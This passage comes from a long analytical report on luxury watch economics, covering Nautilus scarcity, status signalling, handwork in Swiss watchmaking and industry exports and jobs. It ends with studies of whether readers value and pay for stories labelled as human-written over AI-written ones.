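| 2,000 | 8,000 | $140,000 | $60,000 |
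| 4,000 | 6,000 | $110,000 | $30,000 |
| 6,000 | 4,000 | $80,000 | none |
| 8,000 | 2,000 | $50,000 | −$30,000 |

More supply also lowers the price of ordinary goods, because the seller has to find less keen buyers. Here all buyers are equally keen, and the price falls because the watch becomes less desirable. If the maker sells 2,000 watches at the list price, it takes in $160 million. It could triple that by making 6,000, but the original owners would each lose $60,000 in resale value and the queue would disappear. If it misjudged demand and made 8,000, nobody would pay the list price. A cautious maker that wanted to keep its customers would stay well below 6,000.

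The resale price of the 5711 doesn't prove that real buyers think this way, since the price of any popular product may rise when its maker stops producing it. Henn's auction data offers better evidence. The later of the two versions of the original Nautilus is much rarer, yet collectors pay about the same for both. The white gold 3711 of 2004 had one of the shortest production runs of any Nautilus, but it looks like steel, and collectors still often overlook it. By contrast, when Patek made the 5711 with a green dial in its final year, Phillips sold one for $478,800. It differed from the blue version only in colour, but any enthusiast could recognise it across a table. Rarity seems to add much more to the price when other people can see it.

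### Positional goods

The British economist Fred Hirsch coined the term "positional goods" in 1976, the year the Nautilus came out, but never defined it clearly. Tyssedal (2025), in *What is a positional good?*, argues that he meant scarce goods whose supply can grow little or not at all without a loss of quality. The limit can be physical, as with Leonardo's paintings, or social, when people enjoy a good less as more of them have it.

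Both kinds of limit apply to the Nautilus. The supply of steel 5711s is now physically fixed, unless Patek makes more. Patek could make many more 5811s, but doing so would spoil part of what people like about them.

Hirsch described what happens when too many people want such a good. It may become crowded, like a suburb that people moved to for the countryside. Sellers may in effect auction it to the richest buyers. Or people may face a longer obstacle course, as when employers ask for higher degrees for the same jobs. The Nautilus has both an resale market that works like an auction and, at Patek itself, an obstacle course. Hirsch thought such courses were wasteful because everyone works harder for the same number of places. Patek, however, earns money from its course, because much of the effort consists of buying its other watches.

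### When it makes sense to overpay

Leibenstein assumed that a high price can make something more desirable. In *Conspicuous Consumption, Pure Profits, and the Luxury Tax*, Bagwell and Bernheim (1992) asked why it should, since a rich person who wants to look rich could buy more or better things at a fair price instead of paying extra for a label.

In their model, households care about what they consume and about how rich others think they are. Several companies sell the same good under different labels. Buying it shows wealth only if poorer households would have to give up too much to do the same. They usually would, because every extra dollar they spend on show comes out of things they need more. The rich can then deter imitators by spending more, and competition keeps prices down to the cost of production.

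The possibility of bankruptcy changes this. A household that has already spent nearly everything on looking rich loses little by spending more, because the law protects some minimum standard of living if it goes bankrupt. Past a certain point, spending another dollar hurts the rich household more than the poor one, so the rich household can deter imitators better by getting less for its money than by spending more. A poorer household might ruin itself to own ten watches for $100,000, but would be less tempted by one watch for the same amount. The rich buyer also gives up nine watches, but accepts that loss in order to stand apart.

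Under the usual condition, which economists call the single-crossing property, extra spending always hurts the poorer household more. *Veblen Effects in a Theory of Conspicuous Consumption* (Bagwell and Bernheim, 1996) shows that Veblen effects cannot ordinarily arise when this property holds, but may when it fails. Luxury brands can then charge more than cost even with many competitors, because the same product at a lower price is a weaker signal.

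The model explains how a label can be worth paying for, but it fits the Nautilus badly because it works best for goods that are hard to resell, and a Nautilus is very easy to resell. A person who pays $82,021 for a watch worth twice as much gives up only time and whatever they spent on the earlier watches. The companies in the model would also sell to anyone willing to pay, so there would be no queue. The model better describes the Pateks that lose a fifth of their value when they leave the shop. The queue for the Nautilus seems to come more from a snob effect, combined with Patek keeping the list price below what people will pay.

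### Mechanism, family and money

Most owners would probably give other reasons for buying a Nautilus, such as a love of fine mechanisms. Some certainly mean it, but the movement cannot explain the price. Faurote notes that Patek puts the same movement in the 5811 and in the Aquanaut, a simpler steel watch that costs $27,257 new and resells for about $70,100. Gold explains some of the price difference between the two, but the old 5711, whose case also contains no gold, resells for $44,000 more than the Aquanaut. Patek also makes a round mechanical watch for women that resells below retail, so a buyer who only wanted a Patek movement could get one at a discount without queuing.

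Small brands such as Baltic and Halios sell mechanical watches for a tiny fraction of the price of a Nautilus, to people who could get better accuracy for less with a quartz watch. These buyers can hardly be showing off their wealth, though they may enjoy the respect of other enthusiasts. So mechanical watches can appeal to people without being very expensive, but that appeal doesn't explain why anyone would wait ten years for one model.

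The wish to leave something to one's children has much the same weakness, since another Patek would serve as well. Still, families who keep their watches matter a great deal to the market. Graham writes that Patek's ideal customer keeps the watch until death, because it then never competes with new ones. Patek's purchase rules are partly a way of finding such people. Many Nautilus owners may therefore sincerely want an heirloom, even if the price depends on others who want something else.

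Investment is a stronger rival to status as an explanation for the queue. Someone who paid $17,200 for a 5711 in 2006 could have sold it in November 2026 for a gain of about 9.9 per cent a year, before insurance, servicing and the dealer's cut. That is close to Graham's figure for the long-run return on American shares. But the good return went to people whom Patek allowed to buy at retail. Someone who bought at the resale price in early 2021 had gained only about 4 per cent in total by late 2026.

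Speculation probably explains much of the rise before 2022 and the fall after it, but it is less likely to explain why the 5711 still sells for over three times its last list price, several years after the easy profits ended. Investors also need to sell eventually to someone who wants the watch for another reason, unless they are all relying on other investors. Status is the best candidate, although the design has admirers too. Henn describes a bracelet that feels like a silk band and a dial that shifts from blue to black in the light. But beauty cannot explain why a green dial sells for several times as much as a blue one.

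### Near-perfect copies

A counterfeit that fools other people would give its owner the look and status of a Nautilus. Dealers now warn of such copies, known in the trade as "super-clones", as in Luxury Of Watches' *Patek Philippe Nautilus* (2026). Dealers have an interest in scaring buyers into paying for authentication, and it is hard to know how many people wear these copies.

Nautilus prices rose in 2026 with good copies already on sale. If buyers cared only about impressing strangers, the copies should have pushed down the price of the original. There may be too few copies so far to do that. Buyers probably also care about what a copy cannot provide, including an official record of the watch's origin, a high resale price and the knowledge that they own the real one. Henn urges collectors of old Nautiluses to ask Patek for an extract from its archive, which confirms details such as the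 watch's original dial.

Veblen's example of the spoon seems to predict this reaction to fakes, because the owner loses most of the pleasure in the spoon on learning that it is one. But an investor would be just as upset, and so would someone who had inherited the spoon from a grandmother. The reaction is therefore good evidence that provenance matters to buyers, but it does little to establish why.

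Counterfeits can also harm people who never buy one. In a 1986 magazine article quoted in Word Spy's *snob effect*, the economist Carl Shapiro considered a $25 "Rolex" whose buyer knows it is fake and enjoys wearing the name. He argued that it injures only the owners of real ones, whose watches become less exclusive. In the numerical example above, a convincing copy would have the same effect as an increase in supply, except that the maker of the real watch would earn nothing from it.

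### Quartz for women

A luxury watch evidently doesn't have to be mechanical. In 1980 Patek began selling a 27-millimetre quartz Nautilus for women, which it advertised alongside the men's version as "you and me" watches. The company still sells quartz watches to women. The quartz Aquanaut Luce costs $24,632, about a tenth less than the larger mechanical Aquanaut.

The quartz model that resells at a discount has 36 diamonds. This fits Graham's view that women, unlike men, did not need a mechanical watch as a substitute for jewellery. But he overstates this when he writes that women never took to mechanical watches, since Patek now makes a mechanical steel Nautilus for women at $35,884.

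Quartz does not seem to cause the resale discount either, because Patek's round mechanical watch for women also sells below retail. Supply relative to demand is the more likely reason. Among Patek's watches, resale price seems to depend more on whether the company restricts a model than on whether the model is mechanical or quartz.

### Graham and Gruber on the brand age

Graham thinks all this has been bad for watches. Good designers look for the right answer, so those working on the same problem tend to arrive at similar results. A brand needs its products to look different, and once others have found the best shape for a watch, it can be different only by choosing a worse one. He allows exceptions for fields that are very large, such as painting, or still unexplored, but watch design is neither. His main example is the Nautilus, which was 42 millimetres wide when the most expensive men's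 watches had been 32 or 33, and had what he calls gratuitous knobs on either side. He thinks it was designed to be easy to recognise from across a room.

The Nautilus is a less clear case than Graham suggests. The knobs are hinges from the original case, which closed in a way that helped make the watch waterproof to 120 metres. Patek has since changed the construction but kept the knobs, now mostly so that people recognise the watch. But the first Nautilus was only 7.5 millimetres thick, slightly thinner than the 8 millimetres Graham gives for an expensive watch of the 1950s or 1960s. He regards thinness as the finest achievement of that period, and the Nautilus matched it.

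The technology blogger Gruber replied that the market for mechanical watches has never been "more fun or vibrant". He is interested in small companies such as Baltic and Halios rather than the big Swiss brands. He thinks phones are a better example of what Graham fears, since one brand defines the market and everyone else copies it.

Gruber offers his own taste and two examples, gives no sales figures, and does not defend the Nautilus. Graham mentions that a few independent makers are trying hard to make good watches, but takes their difficulties as a sign of how strong the pressure against them is. They could both be right about different parts of the market. A luxury brand that depends on being recognised has good reason to avoid the obvious design, while a small company selling to enthusiasts can use it as long as they keep buying.

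### What could end it

Ordinary bubbles burst when speculators get carried away. Graham thinks Patek's is safer because the head of the company controls the supply and can cool the market. The fall in resale prices after 2022 suggests that this control is limited, since Patek does not set those prices. It also suggests that the market can lose much of its speculative demand without collapsing.

Graham sees two serious dangers for Patek. A future head of the company might manage supply badly, for instance by making too many watches in a year when it needs money. Or people might stop wearing mechanical watches altogether. Graham expects this if a second electronic wrist device becomes as popular as the smartwatch, because nobody will wear three things on their wrists. Young rich people would then see the mechanical watch as something for old men. That would be much harder for Patek to fix,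 since making fewer watches does not help if nobody wants them.

The Nautilus could also go out of fashion, as it did once before. In the 1980s buyers preferred a smaller version, and sales of the original fell so far that Patek dropped it. Tastes may be changing again, as Henn notes a renewed interest in smaller watches, and four of the ten best performers on Chrono24's index over the past year have square cases. If the Nautilus did go out of fashion, buyers would probably spend most of the money on other mechanical watches instead. That would be bad for people who had bought a Nautilus as an investment but would make little difference to the craft.

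## Rolex and the independent makers: how much handwork and how many jobs survived

A factory can make a mechanical watch with almost no handwork. In 2013 Swatch launched the Sistem51, a self-winding watch with a 51-part movement that machines assemble from start to finish. A laser sets its rate in the factory, and a watchmaker can't adjust it later. The watch cost about 150 francs and was as fully mechanical as a Patek Philippe Nautilus. The return of the mechanical watch therefore does not prove that the craft returned too.

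### What people do by hand

Making a watch has four main stages: cutting the parts from metal, finishing their surfaces, assembling them, and adjusting the watch until it runs at the right rate in every position. "Handmade" can refer to any of these, so the word means little unless the maker specifies which. A part can be handmade even if it was cut with a machine, as all gears are, provided a person guided the tool. A watchmaker using a hand-operated lathe judges the depth of each cut and can ruin the part with one slip, whereas an engineer programs a computer-controlled lathe once and it repeats the cut thousands of times.

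Cutting parts by hand does not make them better. Machines work to within a few thousandths of a millimetre and their parts are interchangeable, whereas a watchmaker who cuts by hand often has to fit each part to its neighbours. Hand finishing makes a more visible difference. Some of it removes burrs and tool marks, but most is for appearance. Collectors look for sharp inward corners on polished edges because a rotating cutter leaves such corners rounded, and someone has to sharpen them by hand.

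The Hand Made 1, which the Swiss company Greubel Forsey introduced in 2019, is at the opposite extreme from the Sistem51. Rolex is somewhere in between.

| Stage | Sistem51 | Rolex | Hand Made 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting parts | Machines | Machines | People using hand-operated tools |
| Finishing | Machines | Mostly machines for the movement; people do much of the polishing of cases and bracelets | People |
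| Assembly | Machines | People, with machines for repetitive steps | People |
| Adjustment | Laser | People set the rate and machines test it | People |

Rolex made about 1.15 million watches in 2025, according to Morgan Stanley estimates in Revolution's *What we can learn from Morgan Stanley’s Ninth Annual Swiss Watch Report*. That is too many to cut the parts by hand. Even if Rolex employed half the people in the Swiss watch industry, which is certainly too high, and each worked 1,800 hours a year, that would come to about 50 hours a watch, compared with 6,000 for a Hand Made 1. The 50 hours would include the time of managers, engineers and sales staff.

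The work at Rolex is still skilled. Rolex counts more than 150 professions among its staff and trains people in workshops alongside the production lines. But most of them specialize in one part of the process, as most Swiss watch workers did before 1970. Machine-cut parts were normal then too, and final assembly was the stage that still depended on handwork.

Much more expensive brands also rely on machines. Audemars Piguet made an estimated 50,000 or more watches in 2025, up from 30,000 a few years earlier. Its chief industrial officer, Lucas Raggi, explained how in Watches by SJX's *State of the Industry* (2026), distinguishing industrialisation (engineering each process so that quality stays constant) from automation (having machines do the work). In the company's new factory, 66 robots bring parts to the watchmakers, who used to lose time walking and waiting. Raggi says people still assemble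 every watch by hand, and that the company's main difficulty is finding enough people with the skill to do it.

This is Audemars Piguet's own account, and the company has good reason to stress handwork. Still, the shortage he describes is plausible, and it would mean the robots are helping watchmakers produce more rather than replacing them. The company is also redesigning its movements to need less work. One recent ultra-thin chronograph has fewer components than the company's ordinary chronograph and uses circular clips in place of some screwed-down parts. A brand can therefore keep its promise of hand assembly while steadily reducing the handwork each watch needs.

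### How Rolex turned to marketing

Rolex, Omega and Longines were all making good watches in factories long before quartz arrived. Rolex stood out more for how early it changed what it told customers. École de Paris du management's *Rolex and the transformation of the watch into a status symbol* reports that Donzé attributes the company's success to a combination of Swiss mass production and American marketing.

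In 1947 Rolex hired the London branch of the American advertising agency J. Walter Thompson. According to Europa Star, Rolex still advertised its precision certificates prominently in the early 1950s, but in 1952 the agency proposed advertisements built around stories. André Heiniger, who ran the company from 1964 to 1992, took this approach much further, and Rolex began to talk more about the successful people who wore its watches than about the watches. According to Donzé's history, *The Making of a Status Symbol*, Heiniger "virtually ceased product innovation" and concentrated on the reputation of existing models (quoted in Coronet Magazine's *Book Review*, 2025).

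The change took about a decade, and in that time Rolex advertised both the accuracy of its watches and the people who wore them. Donzé told Europa Star that the Swiss engineers wanted a campaign about technical innovation, but the American agency vetoed it. He warns against seeing the outcome as inevitable, since the company probably thought it too risky to drop precision from its advertising all at once.

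Rolex therefore had much less to lose than Omega when cheap quartz watches took away accuracy as a selling point. In 1977, while Omega and Longines were struggling, Rolex bought a building in central Manhattan for $15 million. "Virtually ceased" seems a little strong, because Rolex launched its own quartz watch that same year and now guarantees its mechanical watches to within two seconds a day. But it treated engineering as a way to protect the brand's reputation rather than the main reason to buy.

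Marketing's contribution is hard to separate from that of the factories because each depended on the other. Donzé describes a Rolex as a luxury that an ordinary buyer can hope to own one day. The company could appeal to such buyers only if it made a great many watches, which it could not have done with handwork at every stage. A Rolex now sells for about 14,000 francs on average, which is expensive for a watch but would be very cheap for one that took thousands of hours to make.

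### The independent makers

A few people learned to do nearly everything themselves. The best known was George Daniels (1926–2011), an Englishman who taught himself the thirty or more trades that the industry had divided among specialists. He spent about 2,500 hours on each watch and finished only a few dozen in his career. He also invented an escapement that needs less oil. Omega began selling watches with it in 1999 and went on to make them by the hundred thousand. Far more people now work on these watches in Omega's factories than ever made watches in workshops the way Daniels did.

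Roger Smith, who later became Daniels's only apprentice, spent well over a year making a pocket watch by hand to impress him. Daniels rejected it because it looked handmade. He accepted Smith's second watch, which took about five more years and sold at auction in 2023 for $4.9 million. Daniels considered visible traces of handwork a fault and thought a watchmaker had to be skilled enough to remove them. A buyer who wants proof of handwork may therefore have to rely on the maker's word, or on details such as the sharp inward corners.

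In the Vallée de Joux, north of Geneva, Philippe Dufour made about 200 copies of the Simplicity, a plain three-hand watch, mostly between 2000 and the early 2010s, working alone or with a little help. At that rate he can't have spent more than a few hundred hours on each, a fraction of what Daniels needed. Most of that time went into the finishing, for which he is famous.

| Maker | Hours per watch | Watches a year | People | Price |
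|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniels | About 2,500 | About one | One | Millions at auction |
| Smith | Over 1,000 (implied) | Under 20 | About a dozen | Well over £100,000 |
| Dufour, Simplicity | A few hundred at most (implied) | 15–20 | One, with some help | Under 50,000 francs when new |
| Greubel Forsey, Hand Made 1 | 6,000 | Two or three | Seven to ten (implied) | About 800,000 francs |

Greubel Forsey says that it makes 95 per cent of the Hand Made 1 with hand-operated tools, including the balance spring, which almost every other company buys from a specialist. The exceptions include the sapphire crystals, the jewels, the seals and the mainspring. Each watch takes 6,000 hours, which is 3.3 years of one person's work at 1,800 hours a year. Two or three watches a year therefore support seven to ten people, and each person's work brings in about 240,000 francs a year. That has to pay for wages,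 the workshop, materials and selling costs, so the business is viable but hardly extravagant. The company also has income from the watches it makes with modern machine tools, which are most of its output.

A hundred workshops of this size would employ perhaps 850 people, a little over 1 per cent of the Swiss watch industry. Together they would need to sell about 250 watches a year for a total of 200 million francs. Rich buyers could easily afford that, since they already spend billions of francs a year on Swiss watches costing more than 50,000 francs. Yet very few such workshops exist, and one reason must be that hardly anybody can do the work. But if many buyers insisted on hand-cut parts, more companies would surely have trained people to make them. Most people who buy an expensive mechanical watch seem satisfied with machine-cut parts and some hand finishing. The larger independent brands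 also make their watches this way. Goulard, in *Morgan Stanley’s 2025 Top 50 Watch Brands Report*, names three that appear to have increased their revenue in 2025: F.P. Journe, H. Moser & Cie. and MB&F.

Some of the best makers feared that the complete craft would die out. Greubel, Forsey and Dufour spent several years teaching Michel Boulanger, a French watchmaking teacher, to build a watch with traditional tools so that he could pass the methods on. Boulanger's prototype sold for about $1.5 million in 2016. Even a watchmaking teacher needed years of instruction, which suggests that ordinary training had preserved little of this knowledge.

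### What "Swiss Made" guarantees

Most of these watches are labelled Swiss Made, which is not a measure of handwork. Under the rules in force since 2017, a company may use the label only if it develops the watch, puts the movement in its case and carries out the final inspection in Switzerland. The movement must be Swiss, and at least 60 per cent of the watch's manufacturing cost must arise in Switzerland. The movement must meet a similar 60 per cent test, and Swiss parts must make up at least half the value of its components.

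If a watch costs 1,000 francs to make, the company can spend up to 400 francs abroad and still label it "Swiss made". It can spend the other 600 on watchmakers' wages or on running an automated line, because the rule treats both the same. The Sistem51 therefore qualifies even though no person assembles it, while Smith's watches can't because he works on the Isle of Man.

The calculation also allows exceptions for materials that Switzerland cannot supply. In 2025 the authorities added patterned Damascus steel to these exceptions, according to the Federation of the Swiss Watch Industry's *Rapport annuel 2025* (2026). The rule is a reasonable way to keep production in the country and probably protects many jobs, but the idea that it guarantees craftsmanship comes from advertising.

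### Fewer watches and more money

Switzerland exported 14.6 million watches in 2025, worth 24.4 billion francs. In 1974, the peak year for the old industry, watch exports were worth 3.7 billion. Swiss prices have since risen roughly 2.3-fold, so the trade now earns nearly three times as much in real terms from a small fraction of the volume.

Over the past decade, Swiss exports have continued to shift towards fewer, more expensive watches. *Swiss Watch Industry 2026* (Faurote, 2026) cites a calculation by the consulting firm Deloitte that the number of watches exported fell by 43 per cent between 2016 and 2025, while their value rose by 34 per cent. The average export price rose by 133 per cent to 1,672 francs. These figures exaggerate the growth because 2016 was a poor year. Compared with 2015, when Switzerland exported 28.1 million watches worth 20.2 billion francs, the value had risen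 by only 21 per cent by 2025.

Most of the money comes from a small share of the watches. The figures below are export prices, which are well below what shops charge.

| Export price, 2025 | Watches | Share of units | Share of value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 200 francs | 8.3 million | 57% | Under 3% |
| 200–3,000 francs | 4.4 million | 30% | About 17% |
| Over 3,000 francs | 1.87 million | 12.8% | About 80% |

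Morgan Stanley estimates that watches priced above 50,000 francs made up 1.4 per cent of units and 37 per cent of export value, or about 200,000 watches at an average of 44,000 francs. The 50,000 francs must be a retail price, since the average export value is lower. The bank also attributes 89 per cent of the year's growth to these watches. Total exports fell in 2025, so the bank presumably means growth within the parts of the market that grew.

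In 2025, Switzerland still exported more quartz watches (9.4 million) than mechanical ones (5.2 million). The Federation of the Swiss Watch Industry's *Swiss watch exports* (2025) gives the latest detailed split by value, which is for 2024.

| Watches exported | 2018 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical, units | 7.5 million | 5.4 million |
| Mechanical, value | 16.3 billion francs | 21.2 billion francs |
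| Mechanical, average price | 2,170 francs | 3,950 francs |
| Quartz and other electronic, units | 16.2 million | 10.0 million |
| Quartz and other electronic, value | 3.6 billion francs | 3.6 billion francs |
| Quartz and other electronic, average price | 220 francs | 360 francs |

Mechanical watches brought in 86 per cent of the value of Swiss watch exports in 2024. But Switzerland exported 29 per cent fewer of them than in 2018, so people are paying more for mechanical watches without buying more of them. Mechanical exports had risen from about 4.3 million in 2008 to 7.5 million in 2018, and have since lost most of that gain. Even the 2018 figure was about a tenth of the 71 million pieces, nearly all mechanical, that Switzerland exported in 1970. Morgan Stanley nevertheless describes the number of mechanical watches as more or less stable over the long run, while the number of quartz watches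 has halved since 2011.

### The largest brands

About 450 Swiss brands compete for this market, but Morgan Stanley estimates that the four largest take 55 per cent of sales. Rolex alone takes about 33 per cent.

| Brand, 2025 | Sales, Morgan Stanley | Sales, Vontobel | Watches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rolex | 11.0 billion francs | 10.5 billion | 1,150,000 |
| Cartier | 3.5 billion | – | 695,000 |
| Audemars Piguet | 2.6 billion | Over 2.4 billion | Over 50,000 |
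| Patek Philippe | 2.5 billion | – | 72,000 |
| Omega | 2.2 billion | 1.7 billion | – |

These are all outside estimates, because the companies do not publish sales by brand. The Swiss bank Vontobel puts Omega 24 per cent below Morgan Stanley's figure, and Omega's owner, Swatch Group, has publicly disputed Morgan Stanley's numbers. The brands are also hard to compare because, as Watches by SJX points out, Audemars Piguet sells directly to customers and keeps the retailer's margin, while Rolex and Patek sell mostly through dealers. Rolex would still rank first after any plausible correction.

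Rolex accounts for more of the expensive mechanical watches than its share of sales suggests. Almost every Rolex must have a factory price above 3,000 francs, and Switzerland exported only 1.87 million watches above that price. Even counting watches sold within Switzerland, more than half of all expensive Swiss watches are probably Rolexes. So a company that uses machines wherever they do the job well probably makes most of the expensive watches that people cite as proof that a craft can survive a better technology.

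High prices also bring in profit without more production. Morgan Stanley estimates that Rolex, Patek, Audemars Piguet and Richard Mille, all privately owned, earned about 76 per cent of the industry's operating profit of 7.9 billion francs. According to Vontobel, Patek and Audemars Piguet increased their revenue in 2025 without selling more watches. Rolex made about 2 per cent fewer watches than in 2024, its second decline in a row. Both banks think it did so deliberately to protect prices, though the switch to a new movement may also have slowed production. Rolex's programme for certifying used watches handled more than 500 million francs of sales, more than the entire business of its sister brand, Tudor. Those sales require servicing and authentication, but not the manufacture of new watches.

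### Tariffs and the recovery of 2026

American tariffs make recent export figures hard to interpret. For decades the United States charged about 5 per cent on Swiss watches. It added 10 per cent in April 2025, imposed a surcharge of 39 per cent in August, and in December cut the total to 15 per cent, backdated to November. Importers stocked up before the increases, and Swiss watch exports to the United States rose by 150 per cent in April 2025 but fell by only 0.5 per cent over the whole year.

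In 2026, comparison with the previous year made the industry's export growth look stronger. La Télé's *Les exportations horlogères suisses progressent de 9,1 % en octobre* (2026) reports total exports of 22 billion francs in the first ten months, up 3.4 per cent. Exports to the United States rose by 61 per cent in October, compared with a month when the 39 per cent tariff was in force. IDEX Online's *US Surge Drives 11.7% Rise in Swiss Watch Exports* makes the same point about September and concludes that the figures do not show a comparable rise in demand.

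The number of watches Switzerland exports has grown faster than their value. It exported about 1.5 million in October 2026, 177,000 more than a year earlier, according to La Télé (which prints "milliard", or billion, but must mean million). In the first half of the year, exports of mechanical watches with an export price below 500 francs rose by 23.8 per cent and were the main source of growth in volume, according to the Federation of the Swiss Watch Industry's *Swiss watch exports in the first half of 2026*. It is too early to call this a revival of cheap mechanical watches after their long decline. A revival would help the factories that make ordinary movements much more than it would help hand finishers.

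### Where the jobs are now

The industry employed 64,807 people at the end of September 2025, according to the employers' census in Swissinfo's *Swiss watch industry records first job decline since Covid*. That is 27 per cent fewer than the 89,000 employed in 1970 but almost twice as many as in 1985. The industry lost 56,000 jobs between 1970 and 1985 and has since added back about 32,000, or 57 per cent of them.

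The usual account of a lost mass industry and a small luxury trade understates this recovery, which came even though exports kept shrinking. The next table includes loose movements as well as watches so that the years are comparable.

| | 1970 | 1985 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People employed | 89,000 | 33,000 | 65,600 |
| Watches and movements exported | 71.4 million | 37.4 million | 18.0 million |
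| Exported per person | About 800 | About 1,130 | About 270 |

The industry now produces a quarter as many pieces per person employed as it did in 1985. An expensive mechanical watch, including its case and bracelet, takes more work to make than a cheap quartz one. Luxury brands also employ people to design, market, sell and service their watches. The census figures above don't separate those jobs from watchmaking. The association that runs the census also covers microtechnology, so some of the recovery may have little to do with watches. Still, the luxury trade clearly created many jobs.

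The new jobs mostly did not go to the people who had lost theirs. A watchmaker laid off at 45 in 1975 turned 65 in 1995, before most of the growth. Switzerland's population has also grown, from about 6.3 million to 9.1 million. The industry employed 14 of every thousand residents in 1970 and employs about 7 now.

Employers want skilled people. The proportion of highly skilled staff rose in 2021, according to Swissinfo's *The Swiss watch industry has retained staff in 2021*. Swissinfo's *Swiss watchmakers must boost training to meet labour shortages* reported a forecast that the industry would have to train or recruit almost 4,000 people by 2026. But only 1,466 of those places were new jobs, and 62 per cent of the need came from early retirements, so the industry needed most of its recruits to maintain its existing skills.

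Those skills are mainly the ones that modern factories use, such as assembling movements, polishing cases and setting up machine tools. Few people still practise the older ones. Even at Rolex, according to Coronet Magazine, the people who recreate old manufacturing techniques with antique tools belong to a specialised team that restores old watches. Revenue has recovered completely and employment by more than half, but very few people now make a whole watch by hand.

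Recent job losses have come mainly in the cantons that make parts. In 2025 employment fell by 4.2 per cent in Vaud, 3.5 per cent in Neuchâtel and 3.2 per cent in Jura, while it rose by 3 per cent in Geneva. Short-time working, in which employees work fewer hours and public insurance covers part of their lost pay, prevented larger cuts. By mid-2026 some suppliers had nearly used up that support, and others had already cut staff.

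In Deloitte's survey of 42 executives at supply companies, 43 per cent called the long fall in export volumes a major structural risk. A brand can double its prices without ordering more parts, because a 50,000-franc watch doesn't need ten times as many screws and gears as a 5,000-franc one. Finer finishing can make up for some of the lost volume, and another 36 per cent said they would have to offset the fall with higher-value work and innovation.

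## Books, pictures and music: what people pay for human origin

The price of a luxury watch covers the brand, the metal and the scarcity as well as the work of making it, so we can't tell from it what buyers would pay for handwork alone. To measure that, researchers show people the same kind of object with different accounts of how it was made. The human premium is the extra that people pay for the version described as human-made when the work itself is the same. AI can now write stories and compose songs that many people can't tell from human ones, so researchers can run this test on creative work too.

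### The handmade effect

In 2015 the marketing researchers Christoph Fuchs, Martin Schreier and Stijn van Osselaer published four studies of how a "handmade" label changes what people think of a product. According to a press summary, *Consumers value handmade products* (2015), participants imagined choosing a gift for someone close to them. They saw a list of mugs, soap, leather goods and stationery described as machine-made, then pictures of handmade equivalents, some of which carried hearts or the words "made with love". Many participants were willing to pay up to 17 per cent more for the handmade items.

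This is a small premium, and "up to" suggests that 17 per cent was the top of the range. If a factory's mug sells for $10, a potter could charge at most $11.70 for a similar one, which is worthwhile only if making it by hand costs no more than $1.70 extra. In 2024, by contrast, the average export price of a Swiss mechanical watch was eleven times that of a Swiss quartz one. Those watches also differed in brand and materials, and the label "handmade" probably explains very little of the gap.

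Fuchs and colleagues attributed the effect largely to love. Participants felt that a handmade object symbolically contained its maker's affection for it, and this feeling helped explain the premium even after the researchers accounted for effort, quality, uniqueness, authenticity and pride. In the handWERK interview *Made with Love*, Schreier admits the idea is romantic but sees some truth in it, since a craftsman has chosen the trade and carries out every step, while an assembly-line worker may add a single screw.

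The explanation also limits where the effect should appear. The handmade label increased people's intention to buy gifts for loved ones, but not for more distant acquaintances. People also paid more for a handmade gift when they wanted to express love than when they wanted the best-performing product. According to QUT's *Made with Love*, which describes later research at an Australian university, emotional language about handwork suits shoppers who take their time, and sellers should leave it out for those in a hurry. The effect may therefore be weaker for a song played in the background while someone cooks than for a carefully chosen present.

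*Made in the Image of the Creator?* (2026) extends the idea to creative work and reports that using AI reduces a work's authenticity and the love people find in it. That makes it plausible that people would pay more for human-made work, but their feelings about a work may not affect what they spend on it.

### One story under two labels

In *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, Abel and Johnson (2025) measured both readers' feelings and their spending. In December 2024, 654 Americans read the first part of a short story about a professor troubled by AI. GPT-4 had written the story in the style of the author Jason Brown. Half the participants believed Brown was the author, and the other half learned it came from ChatGPT.

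The story broke off in the middle. Each participant then stated the most they would pay for the ending, out of a 50-cent bonus, and the longest they would work for it, up to six minutes of copying out text. The researchers drew an amount of money or work at random, and anyone who had offered at least that much gave the drawn amount and got the ending. Because offers had no effect on the amount drawn, nobody could gain by understating what the ending was worth to them. The draw was one minute of copying, so nobody had to spend money, though participants had made their offers knowing that they might.

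Participants who knew about ChatGPT rated the story 0.28 standard deviations lower overall, with the largest gaps in authenticity, literary merit and atmosphere. But both groups offered an average of about 18 cents for the ending, differing by only 0.2 cents, and the time they would work for it differed by about two seconds.

Afterwards, 36.6 per cent of participants said they would pay more for human writing. Most of them said it was more meaningful, and many also cared about writers' livelihoods. Within this group, people who saw the AI label rated the story half a standard deviation lower than people who didn't, yet they offered about as much for the ending. *Struggle Premium* (2026) reports that 72.9 per cent of survey respondents said they would pay more for human-made creative work. Abel and Johnson's result is a good reason to read such answers as opinions about AI rather than forecasts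 of spending.

Their experiment could still have missed a small premium. Its margin of error allows a difference of roughly 2.5 cents, or about 14 per cent of the average offer. People who rated the story one standard deviation higher offered 4.8 cents more for the ending, so a drop of 0.28 standard deviations in ratings might be expected to reduce offers by about 1.3 cents, which is too little for an experiment of this size to detect reliably. Participants also made their offers in private, which removed the status motives that help to sell watches, and only after they had become involved in the story. A shopper choosing between two unread books might care more about who wrote them.

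Readers don't always rate AI writing lower either. For *Know Your Author*, Todasco and Cesare (2026) gave 254 Americans one of two 200-word summer stories written by the AI model Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Some readers saw the story credited to a human writer, "J. Taylor", some saw it credited to Claude, and the rest saw no author's name.

| Author named | Readers | Average rating, out of 7 | Typical guess of writing time |
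|---|---|---|---|
| J. Taylor | 77 | 4.72 | 148 minutes |
| None | 94 | 4.37 | 75 minutes |
| Claude | 83 | 4.52 | 6 minutes |

The differences in rating were not statistically significant, and the story with no author's name scored lowest, which a dislike of AI can't explain. But the study was too small to rule out a modest penalty. The gap between the human and AI labels was about 0.14 standard deviations, halfway between zero and the 0.28 that Abel and Johnson found, so the data fit zero or 0.28 about equally well. University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware* describes other experiments in which readers rated creative writing lower when they learned that AI had helped, and researchers had little success in reducing the bias.

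Todasco and Cesare's clearest result is that readers thought a human author had taken more than twenty times as long as Claude to write the same 200 words. Readers who guessed a longer time also tended to enjoy the story more, which the researchers connect with the "effort heuristic", the habit of judging quality by how much work seems to have gone into something. But enjoying the story could easily have led readers to guess a longer time. If apparent effort mattered a great deal, a label that cut the guess from two and a half hours to six minutes should have lowered ratings more than it did.

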